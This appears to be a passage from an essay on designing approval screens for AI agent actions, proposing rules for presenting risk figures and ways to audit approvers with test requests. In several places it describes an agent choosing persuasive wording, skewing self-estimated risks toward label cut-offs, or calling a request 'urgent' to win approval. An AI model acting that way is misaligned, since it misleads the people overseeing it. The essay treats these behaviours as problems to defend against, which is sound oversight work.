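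Neither article prescribes a phrase, a number format or a denominator. A provider could meet the accuracy requirement by writing either "correct in 95% of tests" or "wrong in 5% of tests". The instructions go to the organization that uses the system, so they don't have to be shown to the person approving a particular action. The articles cover only high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that updates a company's customer database would usually fall outside them.

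The Act's original timetable applied both articles to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check which date now applies to its system.

### Seven candidate rules

The medical rules and the experiments suggest seven rules for approval screens, though no law or medical standard provides a ready-made screen. Nobody has tested all seven together on people who approve an AI agent's actions.

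#### Give the absolute risk of each option

The screen should show the risk of the proposed action and the risk of the alternative. The expected-loss rule uses the difference between them, and a fixed limit uses the total. The alternative may be to do nothing, which decision aids must list when relevant. Doing nothing also has risks when the agent is proposing a security patch.

There is strong evidence that relative figures make benefits more appealing, though it comes mostly from hypothetical medical choices. CONSORT recommends reporting the relative figure alongside the absolute one because readers of a trial may want to apply the result to patients with a different baseline risk. An approver is deciding about one action, and a ratio can change impressions even when both risks are shown. The British rule, which allows the absolute risk to be given alone, therefore suits an approval screen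 better. The main difficulty is that the company may not know the baseline risk.

#### State failure and success together

A line that follows this rule states both outcomes, as in "2 in 1,000 updates destroy the records and 998 leave them intact." In experiments on the disease problem, the framing effect disappeared when the sure option mentioned both the people saved and the people not saved. The case for this rule is weaker for ordinary requests, because experiments on descriptions of an AI's accuracy have not clearly shown a framing effect.

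When harm is rare, the large number may also distract from the small one. The FDA warns companies against drawing attention to the low probability of a serious harm, and "998 leave them intact" could do that. Putting the failures first is a sensible but untested precaution. A template that always stated only the failures would also treat every request alike, so the rule of stating both numbers is the first to drop if the screen gets too long.

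#### Keep one denominator and state the period

The risks "1 in 500" and "2 in 1,000" are the same, but someone who compares only the numerators might think the second is twice as large, and someone who compares only the denominators might think it is smaller. The FDA and the decision aid standards both recommend a common denominator. The seat belt experiment provides direct evidence about the time period over which a risk is stated.

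Using the same denominator for every risk is awkward when risks vary enormously. A risk of 3 in a million becomes "0.003 in 1,000", which is hard to picture, and rounding it to zero would wrongly imply that there is no risk. A company could instead set a denominator for each kind of action, such as 1,000 for database updates and 1,000,000 for outgoing emails.

If one click allows 500 fast updates, the screen should give the risk of loss from one update (2 in 1,000) and the chance of at least one loss across all 500 (63%). For the expected-loss rule, it should also give the expected number of losses (one).

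#### Publish the cut-offs behind every label

People interpret words such as "likely" and "medium" so differently that a label alone communicates little. It is less clear that printing the cut-off beside the label, as in "low (below 1 in 1,000)", fixes this.

Cut-offs for risk labels also create distortions. With a boundary at 1 in 1,000, risks of 0.9 and 1.1 in 1,000 get different labels, while 1.1 and 90 in 1,000 could share one. If a model estimates its own risks and training rewards approvals, the training would favor estimates just below the boundary. Once the screen shows the number, the label adds little for the approver. Labels are more useful for deciding which requests go to a person, and the company needs a published cut-off for this even if approvers never see it.

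#### Keep probability apart from severity

The approval screen should give the chance of harm on one line and state on another what the company would lose and whether anyone could restore it. A label such as "medium risk" merges the two.

The support for this rule is mostly logical. The FDA's advice about "only 2%" addresses the case in which a low probability hides a grave harm, but a vivid account of a disaster could also make approvers ignore how unlikely it is. In the experiment on electric shocks, people paid almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as a 99% chance. The severity line should therefore be a plain inventory, such as "all customer records, worth $200,000, no backup".

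#### Name the source of every estimate, or write "unknown"

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard record for each AI agent that a financial institution uses. Every important entry has a source label showing whether the information was measured, checked against the system's settings, taken from a document, vouched for by a named person, or absent. An approval screen could use the same labels and add "estimated by the model".

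For a measured risk, the screen should also give the number of failures and attempts. An agent that has made 400 fast updates without losing a database could truthfully report a failure rate of 0%, but if the real risk were 7.5 in 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no losses in 400 updates (0.9925^400 = 0.05). The screen should therefore say "no losses in 400 updates" rather than "0% risk", which seems to rule out that possibility. Measurements also go out of date, and under the proposal by Hsu and colleagues, a change of model can void an agent's record. If a failure rate was measured on last year's model, the screen should at least give the date.

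No experiment supports this rule, and one result gives reason for caution. When an AI marked the uncertainty of the relations stated in its answers, people checked less. Approvers might likewise take "measured" as a sign that they can approve the request. They might also stop noticing "unknown" if it appears on most requests, although the company would still learn where it lacks data.

#### Let software fill in a fixed template

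The other six rules are easier to enforce if the model doesn't write the screen. A fixed template, filled from recorded commands and stored figures, prevents training from favoring whichever accurate wording wins the most approvals. It also stops approvers from reading meaning into wording that nobody chose for their particular request. The reasoning is strong, but no experiment has compared a template with a model's own wording.

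At British drug companies, the person who certifies promotional material can't be the one who developed it. For a website whose content changes, the certifier has to consider how the parts will appear together but need not certify every possible combination. A software company could copy this procedure by having someone outside the team that builds the agent certify the approval screen's template once. The numbers in it could then vary from one request to the next.

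A template may have no field for a relevant fact, such as the payroll department needing the database in an hour. The screen can therefore include a short comment from the agent below the facts, labeled as unchecked. This gives the agent some room to persuade the approver again, and longer explanations raise people's confidence, so the company should limit the comment's length. The model may also still supply the risk estimate, and a template can't correct that estimate if it is wrong.

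### Tired approvers, invented numbers and neutrality

A screen that follows all seven rules takes longer to read than "Run the test suite". In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, approvers spent about twice as long on the consequence screen as on the plain one. Extra detail can increase unsafe approvals if it makes people stop reading. Suppose half of approvers read a short screen, half of those readers refuse a dangerous request, and everyone else approves it. The unsafe approval rate is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If 80% of readers refuse after seeing a fuller screen, but only 30% of approvers read it, the rate rises slightly to 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 76%.

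This is a good argument against showing the full screen for every request, but a weak one against showing it for the few actions that could destroy a database, provided that an automated check handles most of the others.

Critics could also object that required fields encourage made-up numbers. A model that has to put something in a box marked "risk" can always produce a figure, and "2 in 1,000" seems more scientific than "small". The software should therefore accept "unknown" and reject any figure without a source. It can still help the approver by calculating how large the extra risk would have to be to cancel out the benefit:

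break-even extra risk = benefit / possible loss.

For the fast update, the break-even risk is $300 / $200,000, or 1.5 in 1,000. An approver who doesn't know the exact risk may still be able to judge whether it is probably lower than that. If the possible loss were $20 million, the break-even risk would be 1.5 in 100,000. Even if careful updates never failed, it would take about 200,000 fast updates without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low. An agent that proposes risking $20 million to save $300 almost certainly lacks the data to justify it.

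The purpose of these rules is to stop the agent from choosing, for each request, the wording that suits its proposal. No format is neutral. A template that puts failures first may make approvers more cautious than one that puts successes first, and there is no natural midpoint. But if a fixed template makes people too cautious or too lenient, the company can measure the problem and change the template, which would be much harder if the wording changed with every request.

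### When a rule should yield

Risk figures are a distraction when an action breaks an explicit instruction. Sending raw invoice rows to the auditor, as the agent proposed, was certain to violate the user's restriction, so the screen should begin with that conflict. Figures are also unnecessary when someone can undo the action in a few seconds, and such an action may not need an approval request.

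Urgency can justify a shorter screen. If a server is leaking customer data, an agent asking to disconnect it should state the action and the harm that waiting would cause, and give the denominators later. When only the relative risk is known, showing a range of possible baseline risks is better than inventing an absolute figure. Some harms need more than one probability. If an update could destroy anything from ten records to all of them, the screen should give separate probabilities for a small loss and a large one.

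The company should define these exceptions in advance and use software to determine when they apply. If the model could invoke them itself, it could sway approvers by calling a request "urgent."

### A persuasive request, rewritten

Suppose the agent writes this request for the fast update:

"This is a routine, low-risk database update. The optimized method cuts the cost by 60% with a 99.8% success rate, and I'm confident it's the best option. Do you approve?"

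Both figures are accurate. Suppose also that the company's log contains 24 losses in 12,000 fast updates and 15 losses in 15,000 careful ones. A template could then replace the request with the following:

| Original wording | Line on the new screen | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Routine … database update", "optimized method" | Action: update the customer database by the fast method. Alternative: the careful method. | Software copies the action from the recorded command, and "optimized" praises it |
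| "low-risk" | If it fails: all customer records lost, no backup. Value: $200,000, estimated by the finance department. | The label hid the severity and had no cut-off |
| "99.8% success rate" | Fast: 2 in 1,000 updates destroy the records, 998 leave them intact. Careful: 1 in 1,000 destroy them, 999 leave them intact. | The original gave neither the failures nor the baseline |
| "cuts the cost by 60%" | Cost: $200 fast, $500 careful. | The expected-loss rule needs dollars |
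| "I'm confident" | Source: company log, 24 losses in 12,000 fast updates and 15 in 15,000 careful ones. | The approver can check a log but not a feeling |
| "it's the best option" | No replacement | Weighing the options is the approver's job |
| No mention of scope | This approval covers one update. | The approver needs to know whether the permission carries over |

The new screen doesn't make refusal the right answer, since the fast update still passes the expected-loss rule.

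The counts show that the decision is closer than it seemed. A rough 95% interval for the extra risk runs from almost 0 to about 2 in 1,000, which includes the break-even figure of 1.5 in 1,000. The best estimate favors working fast, but even 27,000 updates are too few to be sure. The words "no backup" may be more useful to the approver than any of the probabilities, because they suggest a third option, telling the agent to make a backup first.

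### Auditing the screen with test requests

A company that adopts such a template can test whether its wording affects decisions. Hsu and colleagues suggest that institutions occasionally mix wrong but harmless proposals in with an agent's real ones, intercept them before they run, and count how many the reviewers catch. The same kind of test can compare two equivalent wordings.

The company first writes test requests, including some that its own rules say approvers should allow and some that they should refuse. Many should be borderline, where wording probably matters most. For each test, software picks one of the wordings at random, such as failures first or successes first, and leaves the rest of the screen unchanged. It records the answer and the time taken, then intercepts the action whatever the approver decides. The company can then calculate the unsafe and legitimate approval rates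 for each wording, and use them to calculate discrimination and leniency.

Each approver should see both wordings, on different tests. Suppose a company gives each of its 200 approvers one test a week and wants to detect a fall in the legitimate approval rate from 90% to 85%. It needs about 680 independent decisions per wording, counting only tests that approvers should allow. If half the approvers always see one wording and half the other, the comparison is less precise because each person's answers tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the comparison takes about 19 weeks. If every approver sees both wordings equally often, differences between people cancel out. The company then needs only 680 × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 610 decisions per wording, which takes about six weeks. However, some approvers may notice the variation and start converting one wording into the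 other.

Before comparing wordings, the company should check that approvers are reading the requests, since inattention would hide any effect of the wording. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals. If the logs show that approvers accept proposals automatically, Hsu and colleagues' scheme no longer classifies the agent as one whose actions a person approves.

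Test requests can also distort what they measure. Suppose one in 10,000 real requests is dangerous, and the company adds 50 dangerous tests for every 10,000 real requests. Then about 98% of the dangerous requests approvers see are tests. Approvers may become more alert, or they may assume that anything alarming is a drill. Telling approvers that tests exist is fair, but the company should keep tests rare and continue them after the comparison ends so that approvers stay alert.

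The company could also vary the wording of real requests, since both versions are true and real requests are far more common. But it usually wouldn't know which requests approvers should have refused, so the results could show a framing effect without showing which wording led to better decisions.

Either kind of audit also shows which wording gets the most approvals, and a team judged on how many tasks its agent completes would be tempted to use that wording. The company should have someone outside that team run the audit, keep the results out of the model's training, and choose the wording that leads to the least combined harm from unsafe approvals and needless refusals.
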